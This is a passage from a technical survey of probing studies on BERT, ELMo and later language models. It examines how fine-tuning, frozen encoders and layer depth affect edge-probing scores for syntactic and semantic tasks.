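Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, observed this rearrangement directly. They fine-tuned five BERT models of different sizes on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and dependency labeling, and compared the vectors before and after. Their method groups vectors that share a label into clusters whose regions must not overlap. If each label has a single cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If the vectors for nouns are scattered among those for verbs, the method produces many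 clusters.

In the smallest model, which has two layers, the part-of-speech vectors formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. For dependency labels, the number of clusters fell from 653 to 46. In the 12-layer model, where each label already had its own cluster, fine-tuning moved the clusters further apart. A probe trained together with an unfrozen encoder would benefit from these changes, and its score would no longer measure what the encoder had learned in pretraining.

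The rearrangement also fits the training examples better than new ones. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between clusters separately in the training and test sets and correlated the two sets of distances. Fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for part-of-speech tagging with a four-layer model, and from 0.82 to 0.44 for a task on the meanings of prepositions. The probe's accuracy on the preposition task also dropped, from 86.26% to 85.08%, but this may be a fluke, since fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy in any other case.

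### What freezing does not prevent

Training a probe on a frozen encoder with random weights shows how much the probe can learn by itself. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) did this with an untrained BERT in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* Their edge probes reached an F1 of 83.9 on part-of-speech tagging and 89.6 on coreference, compared with 97.5 and 95.7 for probes on the pretrained BERT. The untrained BERT had learned nothing about English, so whatever the probes learned about the language must have come from their training labels.

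Edge probing therefore also limits the probe's input and size, and each of the three safeguards guards against a different route to a high score. Take the task of deciding whether Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John". Freezing the encoder prevents it from learning to mark pushers in the vector for "Mary". If the probe received the whole sentence, it could learn without the encoder's help that the pusher usually comes before the verb, so it receives only the span vectors. A large enough probe could still learn a complicated rule for extracting the answer, or memorize many of the training pairs. Keeping the probe small makes this harder but can't rule it out, and a later section covers ways to measure how much the probe itself learns.

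A probe that isn't limited to span vectors can compute part of the sentence structure itself. Liu and colleagues kept ELMo frozen and compared several probes on a task that requires detailed knowledge of the syntax tree, which was to predict, for each word, the label of the phrase three levels above it. A linear probe scored 67.50 and an MLP 78.80. They then added to the linear probe a small recurrent network, trained on the task, that processed the sentence's vectors from left to right. This probe scored 84.96 with slightly fewer parameters than the MLP. A larger version that read in both directions scored 90.38. ELMo was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the probes.

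On grammatical errors, the MLP scored 47.45, close to the recurrent probe's 48.90. Liu and colleagues concluded that for this task the linear probe had been too weak to extract information already in the vectors. For the syntax tree, they concluded that ELMo's vectors lacked some of the necessary information. They needed the recurrent probe to tell these two cases apart, so a probe that reads context is useful for diagnosis even though it is a poor measure of the encoder.

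### What freezing costs

An encoder may hold information that the probe can't easily extract unless the encoder is fine-tuned. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about GPT and leave the question to future work. (The footnote refers to "the LSTM weights", but an LSTM is a recurrent network and GPT is a transformer.)

Freezing the encoder can greatly reduce performance on practical tasks. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) trained BERT to answer questions about a text. When they froze the encoder and trained only the small question-answering layer on top, performance fell by 50–70% on every dataset.

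Merchant and colleagues measured how much of the encoder needs to change. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks, freezing the embeddings and a growing number of layers from the bottom up. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, scores dropped clearly once three or fewer layers could change. Dependency parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen than either of the other tasks.

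The parsing result is surprising because an edge probe on a frozen BERT labels dependencies with an F1 of about 95. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes more layers because it is hierarchical. A parser also has to find each word's head, whereas the edge probe receives the head as one of its spans. The frozen encoder can therefore do very well on the probing task and still need changes deep inside it to support a good parser.

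### Edge probes before and after fine-tuning

Researchers test whether fine-tuning destroys or adds grammatical information by fine-tuning the encoder on another task, freezing it again, and training new probes on its vectors. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, but freezing it still prevents it from learning from the probes' labels.

Merchant and colleagues did this with MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. The table gives the original BERT's F1 and how far the lexical baseline and each fine-tuned encoder were above or below it.

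| Probing task | Original BERT | Lexical baseline | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −24.13 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −15.57 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −6.56 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −13.57 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
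| Coreference | 95.72 | −5.82 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 84.61 | −6.56 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −20.68 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its linguistic information, and describe the changes in probing scores as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about ±0.7 points. This slightly understates the changes, since 11 of the 24 are larger than 0.7 and the largest is six times that size. The comparison with the lexical baseline supports their conclusion better. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the semantic role score by 2.90 points, but the original BERT was 13.57 points above the baseline, so about four fifths of the benefit of context remained. Only one other loss, for coreference after fine-tuning on parsing, was as large relative to the benefit of context.

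The biggest change was a gain of 4.35 points on constituents after training on dependency parsing, which describes a sentence's grammatical structure in a different way. This gain shows why freezing matters, because training an encoder on one kind of grammatical label can make it easier to probe for another. Dependency labeling gained only 0.18 points, even though it is much closer to the training task, because its original score of 95.45 left little room for improvement.

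Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a linear transformation of the vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the dependency tree. This probe's results did improve after fine-tuning on parsing, from about layer 5 upwards. After fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, they got slightly worse, mainly in the final layer.

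### A case where the probe should have changed

Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspected that edge probes were missing real changes. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on four question-answering datasets and probed it for parts of speech, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Their probe was simpler than the original, with a single linear layer after the pooling step. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the semantic role score from 81.1 to 79.9 and left coreference at 81.2.

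They then fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD with random noun phrases in place of the correct answers. The resulting model's F1 on SQuAD was 7.4, compared with 81.9 after normal fine-tuning. The probing scores fell much less, with semantic roles dropping to 74.8, named entities from 93.0 to 86.8, and coreference to 78.9. An edge probe can therefore detect damage to an encoder, though coreference fell by only about two points.

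For a sharper test, they used Quoref, a dataset of questions written to require coreference. In one example, the text names a hitman, Frankie Bono, and later uses "he" when Bono goes to buy a revolver. The model has to give the first name of the person who buys it. A fully fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 of 69.53 on Quoref, while a frozen BERT with only its question-answering layer trained reached 10.23.

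Some questions might still be answerable without coreference, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues removed those that a simple heuristic answered correctly. The heuristic picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question, then a name of the right type in that sentence. They also replaced the pronouns with random strings and removed every question that either model could still answer. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model scored 38.38 and the frozen one 6.76. Yet in the coreference edge probe, the fine-tuned encoder scored 83.11 and the frozen one 81.68 (81.18 in another of the paper's tables). That difference is within the variation between runs.

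Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned encoder must have learned more about coreference, because the question-answering layer is too small to have learned it. But a frozen BERT could contain the link between "he" and "Frankie" and still fail at Quoref if the small layer on top couldn't use that link to find the answer. Fine-tuning may have taught the network to use information it already had, in which case a stable probing score would accurately reflect what the encoder contains.

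Their analysis of the test data gives a stronger reason to distrust the stable score. The two mentions do not corefer in 78.33% of the coreference pairs, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right that often. Their score counts both labels and equals accuracy, whereas Tenney and colleagues reported F1 for coreferent pairs alone. BERT's 81.2 is less than three points above what always answering "no" would score, which leaves little room for any improvement in the encoder to show.

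With the best fine-tuned encoder, the probe's accuracy rose by 13.27 points on coreferent pairs and fell by 1.22 on the other pairs. Because coreferent pairs are about a fifth of the test set, the gain on them added just under three points to the overall accuracy, and the loss on the other pairs took away about one, leaving an overall gain of 1.93. The best encoders had trained on Quoref, as one would expect if fine-tuning had improved their handling of coreference.

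This evidence is suggestive but noisy. The average score, with both labels weighted equally, rose from 59.33 to 67.97 after fine-tuning on Quoref, but the original BERT's score had a standard deviation of 7.99 over five runs. Some of the probes on the original encoder may have learned to predict "no" most of the time.

### What an unchanged score means

The encoder can change a lot without changing the probing score, because researchers train a new probe for each version. Suppose fine-tuning only rotated every vector in the same way, turning h into Rh. The old probe, whose projection is A, would fail on the new vectors. But a new probe could learn the projection AR⁻¹ and get the same score, because (AR⁻¹)(Rh) = Ah. The score therefore measures only whether a probe can still recover the information, which may now be in a different form.

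Zhou and Srikumar's part-of-speech result is a less artificial example. The number of clusters fell from 3,936 to 20, but the accuracy of their two-layer MLP probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%, because the probe could already separate most of the scattered vectors.

Scalar mixing can also hide the changes made by fine-tuning, because a probe that mixes all the layers can put more weight on those that barely changed. Merchant and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned encoders directly by measuring how similar 5,000 tokens were to one another in each, and found that fine-tuning mostly affected the top layers. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the encoder was much like the original up to layer 7. Ray Choudhury and colleagues avoided this problem by probing only the top layer joined to the first. Their scores were still fairly stable, so scalar mixing can't fully explain the stability.

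Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the vectors much more for sentences from the fine-tuning dataset than for sentences from Wikipedia. Edge probing mostly uses news and web text from other corpora, so it may underestimate how much fine-tuning changes the vectors for text from the fine-tuning dataset.

A change in the score is also ambiguous. When training on parsing raises the constituent score, the training may have added information about phrases to the encoder or made existing information easier to extract. When a score falls, the information may be gone or just harder for a small probe to extract.

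### Fine-tuning in larger models

More recent studies have compared larger models before and after further training, though not with edge probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, from a single token's vector. Their models included six pairs in which one model had undergone instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests). The largest pair came from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters per model. At the five depths they tabulate, the linear probe's accuracy differed by at most two percentage points within a pair.

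This agrees with the results on BERT but is a weak test of sentence structure. English words often show their inflection in their spelling, and the probes were already 90–94% accurate at layer 0, before the model had mixed in any context.

Training aimed at syntax has a clearer effect. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to add syntactic information to a model after pretraining, and applies a structural probe to versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B using 3,000 syntax trees from the Penn Treebank. The added information made the trees easier to recover, mainly in the lower and upper layers. As with BERT and parsing, the probing score rose when the further training was close to what the probe measures.

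Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Without training a probe, they applied each model's own output layer to the vectors of its intermediate layers and checked how good the resulting answers were. Fine-tuning improved these answers mostly in the later layers, much as it had mainly changed the top layers of BERT. But they estimated that the components each task depended on were concentrated largely outside the layers that had changed most. How much a layer changes is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the task.

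## What did edge probing find in the first encoders it tested?

Tenney and colleagues trained edge probes on five frozen encoders from 2017 and 2018: CoVe, ELMo, GPT, BERT-base (the smaller BERT) and BERT-large. Far larger models have since replaced them. The full encoder almost always outscored its own context-free word vectors, and the gains tended to be larger for grammar than for meaning. Tenney and colleagues wrote on their poster that "ELMo is great at syntactic tasks, less so at semantics", but the evidence for its strength in syntax is much better than for its weakness in semantics.

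### Scores and gains

The table gives F1 scores for the lexical baseline and the full encoder with scalar mixing, for both ELMo and BERT-large. "Errors removed" is the full encoder's gain over the baseline, divided by 100 minus the baseline score. The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.5 points or less, except where the table gives a wider one.

| Task | ELMo baseline | ELMo full | Errors removed | BERT-large baseline | BERT-large full | Errors removed |
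|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 50% | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 62% | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| – core roles only | 73.6 | 92.6 | 72% | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77% |
| – non-core roles only | 75.4 | 84.1 | 36% | 76.9 | 86.9 | 43% |
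| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 35% | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 (±1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 24% | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 (±1) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 6% | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Coreference, Winograd-style (±3; BERT-large ±6) | 54.3 | 53.5 | −2% | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50% | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

A raw score is a poor guide to what the encoder contributes. ELMo scores 95.6 on named entities and 77.8 on relations. Without context, the probe still reaches 92.0 on entities, because most names have a usual type, but only 55.7 on relations. Context adds 3.5 points for entities and 22.1 for relations.

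Gains in F1 can mislead too, because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo raises F1 from 90.4 to 96.7, a gain of 6.3 points. The baseline was 9.6 points short of 100, so ELMo removes 6.3/9.6, or about 66%, of the errors. For constituents, it gains 15.4 of a possible 30.9 points, or 50%. Context therefore adds more than twice as many points for constituents as for parts of speech, even though it removes a larger share of the errors for parts of speech.

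Error reduction also has weaknesses. 100 minus F1 is only roughly an error rate, because F1 differs from the share of correct answers. When annotators disagree, as they often do about proto-roles, a perfect score is also unattainable, so error reduction understates the improvement. A difference between tasks is most convincing when it appears in both measures.

### Differences between the encoders

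Averaged over the ten datasets, ELMo and GPT both scored 84.4, CoVe 78.1, BERT-base 86.3 and BERT-large 87.3.

CoVe's average is 6.3 points below ELMo's, but its lexical baseline is also 6.3 points lower, so the gap does not show that CoVe makes worse use of context. CoVe's baseline, which uses GloVe vectors, averages 69.1, compared with 75.4 for ELMo's. ELMo computes its layer 0 vectors from the letters of each word, which Tenney and colleagues suggest helps the probe with word forms. The two encoders gain similar amounts from context on average, but their gains differ widely on individual tasks. CoVe gains more than ELMo on constituents (25.4 points against 15.4) and less on relations (9.6 against 22.1).

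In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT scored lower than ELMo, and one possible reason was that GPT had learned from books and ELMo from news. Tenney and colleagues checked this by training a copy of GPT on ELMo's news text. The copy averaged only 0.15 points higher than the original and remained nearly a point behind ELMo, so the kind of text explains very little of the gap, at least on these tasks. (They seem to have compared the "cat" vectors here, since the original GPT matches ELMo with scalar mixing.)

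BERT-large leads ELMo by an average of 2.9 points across the ten datasets, but most of that lead comes from three of them. It leads by 7.8 points on the Winograd-style sentences, 7.4 on ordinary coreference and 4.6 on relations, and by an average of about 1.3 on the other seven. The Winograd-style set, which is the least reliable of the ten, accounts for more than a quarter of the overall lead.

### How much of the gain comes from nearby words?

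Some of the tasks may need only a little context. In "Mary was pushed by John", the words on either side of "pushed" are enough to show that the verb is passive. To measure how much nearby words help, Tenney and colleagues replaced the probe's projection with a convolutional layer (CNN). For each token, the CNN computes a vector from the context-free vectors of that token and its neighbours, using the same learned weights at every position. They tested one version with one neighbour on each side and another with two on each side.

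The CNN closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, averaged over the tasks, when it saw one neighbour on each side, and 79% when it saw two. The gap averages 9.1 points, so words more than two positions away account for roughly two points of ELMo's advantage. The wider CNN did as well as ELMo on constituents and captured 80–90% of ELMo's gain on parts of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles. (The paper uses the word "performance" rather than "gain", but the lexical baseline alone already reaches 93% of ELMo's part-of-speech score, so the range presumably refers to the gain.) It fell further short on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles.

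The comparison with the CNN shows how much of each task a classifier can learn to do from a few neighbouring words, so it is a finding about the tasks as much as about ELMo. It does not show that 79% of the information in ELMo's vectors is local, because the CNN learns from the probing labels while ELMo's layers stay frozen. A score of 84.6 on constituents is not good evidence that ELMo represents phrases nested inside phrases, because a probe with a five-word window does equally well.

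Scores by distance are better evidence that ELMo carries information across a sentence. Tenney and colleagues sorted the dependency targets by the number of tokens between a word and its head. ELMo's F1 fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight tokens between them, while the scores of both CNNs fell rapidly. Distant pairs tend to involve different grammatical relations from adjacent ones, so part of ELMo's decline may reflect harder labels. But all the probes had to predict the same labels at each distance, so label difficulty can't easily explain why ELMo's scores fell so much less than the CNNs'.

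Relation classification needs a different check because the informative word can be anywhere in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues extended the lexical baseline with a bag-of-words feature, which gives the probe the sentence's words but not their order. This feature alone accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's 22.1-point gain, since a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. It accounted for 20–50% of the gain on named entities, depending on the encoder, and much less on the other tasks.

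### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

Some of the gain may come from the encoder's design, since even random weights mix each word with its neighbours. Tenney and colleagues measured this effect with a randomized ELMo, which kept the pretrained layer 0 but had random orthonormal matrices in place of all the weights above it. Multiplying a vector by a square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects it, which scrambles the information without destroying it.

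The randomized ELMo scored well above the lexical baseline, although its upper layers were untrained. The learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's gain over that baseline, so the architecture accounted for up to 30%, or almost three of the nine points. Much of that share probably overlaps with the information the CNN gets from neighbouring words. In the distance analysis, the randomized ELMo also did best on nearby pairs, and its scores fell rapidly as the distance grew, so pretraining seems to matter most for distant pairs.

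An encoder needs surprisingly little text to learn most of what the probes detect. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, ran the ten edge probing tasks on versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, with randomly weighted versions as the baseline. They fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that fewer than 20 million words, less than a thousandth of the largest amount, produce 90% of the possible improvement. The grammatical tasks reached the 90% mark at about 10 million words, while scores on the semantic tasks were still rising slightly after 100 million.

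### Syntax against semantics

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on context-free ones mainly in syntactic tasks, which suggested to them that the encoders represent syntax more than higher-level semantics. The next table gives each encoder's gain over its own lexical baseline, in F1 points. (The paper compares the BERT models with ELMo and with each other, so their gains over their own baselines are easy to miss.)

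| Task | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents | 25.4 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 8.6 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Core roles | 24.7 | 19.0 | 26.9 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Non-core roles | 11.1 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Coreference | 6.3 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
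| Winograd-style | 2.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Relations | 9.6 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 26.2 |

The contrast between core and non-core semantic roles supports the claim well. Core roles such as agent and patient usually follow from a phrase's grammatical position, while non-core roles such as purpose and cause depend more on what the phrase means. Every encoder gained much more on the core roles. A ceiling effect can't explain the difference for ELMo, because its baselines for the two groups were almost the same (73.6 for core and 75.4 for non-core). The test set is also too large for chance to explain it, with about 38,000 core and 16,000 non-core targets. ELMo removed 72% of its baseline's errors on core roles and 36% on non-core roles.

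The comparison still doesn't fully separate syntax from semantics. The non-core group has more labels and fewer training examples, and some non-core roles need hardly any context, since a word like "not" signals negation by itself. These differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap appears in all five encoders.

The proto-role results seem to support the same conclusion, because proto-roles concern the same kind of verb-argument pairs as the core roles but show much smaller gains. However, several of those gains are too small to interpret. If each SPR2 score has an independent error of ±1, the difference between two scores has an error of about ±1.4, which is larger than the gains of ELMo and GPT. Both BERT models gain more than that on SPR2 and clearly improve on SPR1.

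The proto-role datasets are also small, so the probes may have had too few examples to learn to use the context. A small dataset doesn't rule out a large gain, since ELMo gained 22.1 points on relation classification with a training set about as small. But a probe can learn quickly that "caused" signals a cause, and may need many more examples to learn when a participant is aware of what is happening.

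Because of the bag-of-words result, relation classification is only weak evidence against the claim about syntax, even though the task is nominally semantic and has the largest gain of any task for both BERT models. The encoder moves useful information into the vectors of the two nouns, but much of it concerns which other words are in the sentence, and the probe needs little analysis of the sentence's meaning to use it.

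We can learn almost nothing about four of the five encoders from the Winograd-style results. CoVe, ELMo, GPT and BERT-base all scored between 53.5 and 54.9, each within 2.2 points of its baseline, and the interval for a single score is ±3. BERT-large averaged 61.4, with some runs in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. The good runs suggest that its vectors contain information useful for these sentences, which the probe only sometimes learns to extract. The average's ±6 interval is too wide to determine how much useful information there is.

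Tenney and colleagues thought BERT-large's improvement suggested that deeper models might do better on difficult semantic tasks. Later results partly support this. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RoBERTa's score on the same task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, although these results were noisy too. They attribute the delay to the commonsense knowledge the task requires. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% accuracy on the original Winograd challenge by 2019. Those systems were transformers fine-tuned on similar problems, so their scores are not comparable with those of a small probe on a frozen encoder. But they show that the low probing scores did not reflect a lasting limit of transformers.

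The results on ordinary coreference are the strongest evidence against the claim. The paper uses coreference as its example of a semantic task on which context helps less. That is true of CoVe and ELMo, which gained 6.3 and 8.7 points, but the three transformers gained about 15. BERT-large gained slightly more on coreference than on dependencies, and removed a larger share of the errors on coreference (65%) than on constituents (58%). The interval is at most ±0.5, so noise can't explain this. Tenney and colleagues added BERT after first submitting the paper, and their general conclusion fits the recurrent encoders better than it fits BERT.

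Self-attention may explain the difference. It lets a pronoun's vector draw directly on a name many words earlier, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information about the name through every word in between. The experiment can't confirm this, since the transformers also differ from ELMo in training text and depth.

An encoder's gain over the lexical baseline can also understate how much semantic information the encoder contains. The gain measures what the rest of the sentence adds to a word's vector, but much of meaning belongs to individual words. For example, we can infer mostly from the verb "eat" that a rat no longer exists after a cat has eaten it. The baseline may already get this right, in which case the gain leaves it out. The small gains on proto-roles therefore support only the narrower claim that context adds more information about grammatical relations than about the properties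 of the participants.

### Later tests of the claim

Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, compared each probe with a ceiling, the score of a full parser, instead of a lexical baseline. They trained a linear probe on a frozen RoBERTa to parse *Wall Street Journal* sentences, then trained the full parser with fine-tuning on the same data. For grammatical dependencies, the probe scored 81.7 and the full parser 95.2, a shortfall of 13.5 points. For semantic dependencies, which link predicates directly to their arguments and leave out words with no meaning of their own, the scores were 70.7 and 94.2, a shortfall of 23.5. The two ceilings are almost equal, so the difference between them can't explain why the semantic shortfall is so much larger.

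This is good evidence that syntax is easier to extract, but the comparison may have favored the grammatical probe. Its predictions went through an algorithm that finds the best complete tree, which could correct some of its mistakes, while the semantic probe chose each link separately. The task also differs from edge probing, because both probes had to find the links as well as label them.

Semantic role scores may also overstate how well an encoder represents who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that the roles in ordinary text can often be guessed from plausibility, since a boy is more likely to kick a ball than a ball is to kick a boy. They used sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and compared the sentence vectors of BERT, GPT-2,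 Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, the vector for this sentence was closer to that of "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to that of "The author was saved by the lawyer", which preserves them. People judged the sentences with the same roles to be more similar.

The sentence vectors could still encode roles less prominently, so Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, and tested the classifiers on constructions that were not in the training data. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used the attention weights of a single BERT attention head (one of several that each layer runs in parallel) reached 79%. BERT therefore computes information about roles, but this information was hard to extract from the sentence vectors.

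These results are compatible with the high edge probing scores, because Denning and colleagues mainly used one vector for the whole sentence. An edge probe receives the vectors of the verb and the argument, where information about their relation is more likely to be. But the results are a reason not to treat BERT-large's 94.6 on core roles as a measure of how it would do on sentences where word meanings don't help.

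Evidence from a wider range of models is mixed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. When researchers tested which of two sentences a model assigned the higher probability, models generally did better on formal grammar, such as agreement, than on phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial difference between the phenomena. However, the review counted each study only as a success, a failure or a mixed result. Gains of 2 and 15 points could both count as successes, so the review can't show whether probes recover some kinds of structure better than others.

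Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found both syntactic and semantic information in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They estimated a sentence's syntactic component by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its semantic component by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing the syntactic component made a sentence's vector less similar to those of sentences with the same structure, and removing the semantic component made it less similar to that of a paraphrase. Removing the semantic component had little effect on syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic component affected semantic similarity more. The two kinds of information are therefore partly separable, but the experiment does not rank them. The researchers also define semantics as whatever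 a sentence shares with its translations, which is much broader than the properties of a verb's arguments that the proto-role probes had to predict.

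## At which layers does each kind of structure become readable?

Most of the scores so far come from probes that could use all of an encoder's layers at once, so they don't show at which layers each kind of information becomes readable. Tenney and colleagues adapted edge probing to measure this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The classical pipeline is an older approach to natural language processing (NLP) that runs separate programs in sequence. One tags the parts of speech, a second uses the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones find names, semantic roles and coreferring phrases. BERT's layers make the same kinds of information readable in roughly the same order. Later studies of BERT found a similar order but questioned the explanation for it, partly because the distance between the words in a task also affects how many layers a probe needs.

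### Two measures of depth

The first measure is the centre of gravity of the mixing weights. If s_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ and L is the number of the top layer, the formula is:

centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + L × s_L

In a made-up example, a probe gives layers 0 to 4 of an encoder the weights 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The centre of gravity is 0 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.35 + 0.80 = 2.65.

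This number doesn't show how concentrated the weights are. Five equal weights have a centre of gravity of 2, and so does a probe that puts all its weight on layer 2. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and a uniform distribution:

K = Σ s_ℓ ln((L + 1) s_ℓ)

K is 0 when all layers have equal weight and is ln 5, or about 1.61, when one of five layers has all the weight.

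The second measure, the expected layer, comes from cumulative scoring, in which the experimenter trains a separate probe for each depth. The first probe receives only layer 0, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, the next mixes layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top. BERT-large needs 25 probes per task. The gain from a layer is the improvement in the score when the probe can use that layer as well:

Δ(ℓ) = score(ℓ) − score(ℓ − 1)

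The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + L × Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L))

Suppose the scores at layers 0 to 4 are 80, 88, 91, 92 and 92. The gains are 8, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 12. The expected layer is (8 + 6 + 3 + 0)/12 = 17/12, or about 1.42.

The calculation leaves out the 80 points the probe scores at layer 0, so the expected layer describes only the cases in which context helps. It also depends heavily on small gains in the upper layers, because each gain is multiplied by its layer number. If the score at layer 4 were 93 instead of 92, the expected layer would rise to 21/13, or about 1.62, although only one of the 13 points gained would come from that layer.

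### The order in BERT-large

The table lists the results for BERT-large in order of expected layer. The model's top layer is layer 24. The F1 scores come from development data and a new set of probes, so they differ from the BERT-large scores given earlier.

| Task | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.5 | 96.7 | 3.39 | 11.68 |
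| Constituents | 73.6 | 87.0 | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Named entities | 90.6 | 96.1 | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 85.6 | 95.5 | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 81.3 | 91.4 | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 60.7 | 84.2 | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 80.5 | 91.9 | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 77.7 | 83.7 | 9.93 | 12.72 |

Tenney and colleagues summarise the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. This fits constituent labeling, but dependency labeling, which is also a parsing task, comes after named entities on both measures. By centre of gravity, it also comes 0.12 of a layer after semantic roles. The order of the six tasks is otherwise the same on both measures.

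The two measures disagree about relations and proto-roles, which have two of the three highest expected layers but lower centres of gravity than every other task except part-of-speech tagging. The mixing weights for these two tasks were nearly uniform. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, so values of 12.83 and 12.72 show only that the probe drew on all the layers about equally. The weights for the grammatical tasks were more concentrated, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that syntactic information is easier to localise than semantic information. They left open whether BERT represents the semantic properties poorly or whether these properties are naturally spread over many layers.

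The place of proto-roles at the end of the order is also uncertain, because the full encoder gains only 6.0 points over layer 0 on this task. If noise added one more point at layer 24, the expected layer would rise from 9.93 to about 11.9. That shift is almost four times the spread between relations, coreference and proto-roles. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the gap between part-of-speech tagging and coreference, which is six layers and comes from two large datasets.

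### Why the two measures give different depths

All eight expected layers are below 10, while all the centres of gravity are above 11. In BERT-large, the biggest gains occur in roughly the first seven layers, but the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can label many examples correctly from a word and its immediate neighbours, and these easy examples produce most of the improvement in the score. Harder examples may need many more layers, but there are fewer of them, so they affect the expected layer less.

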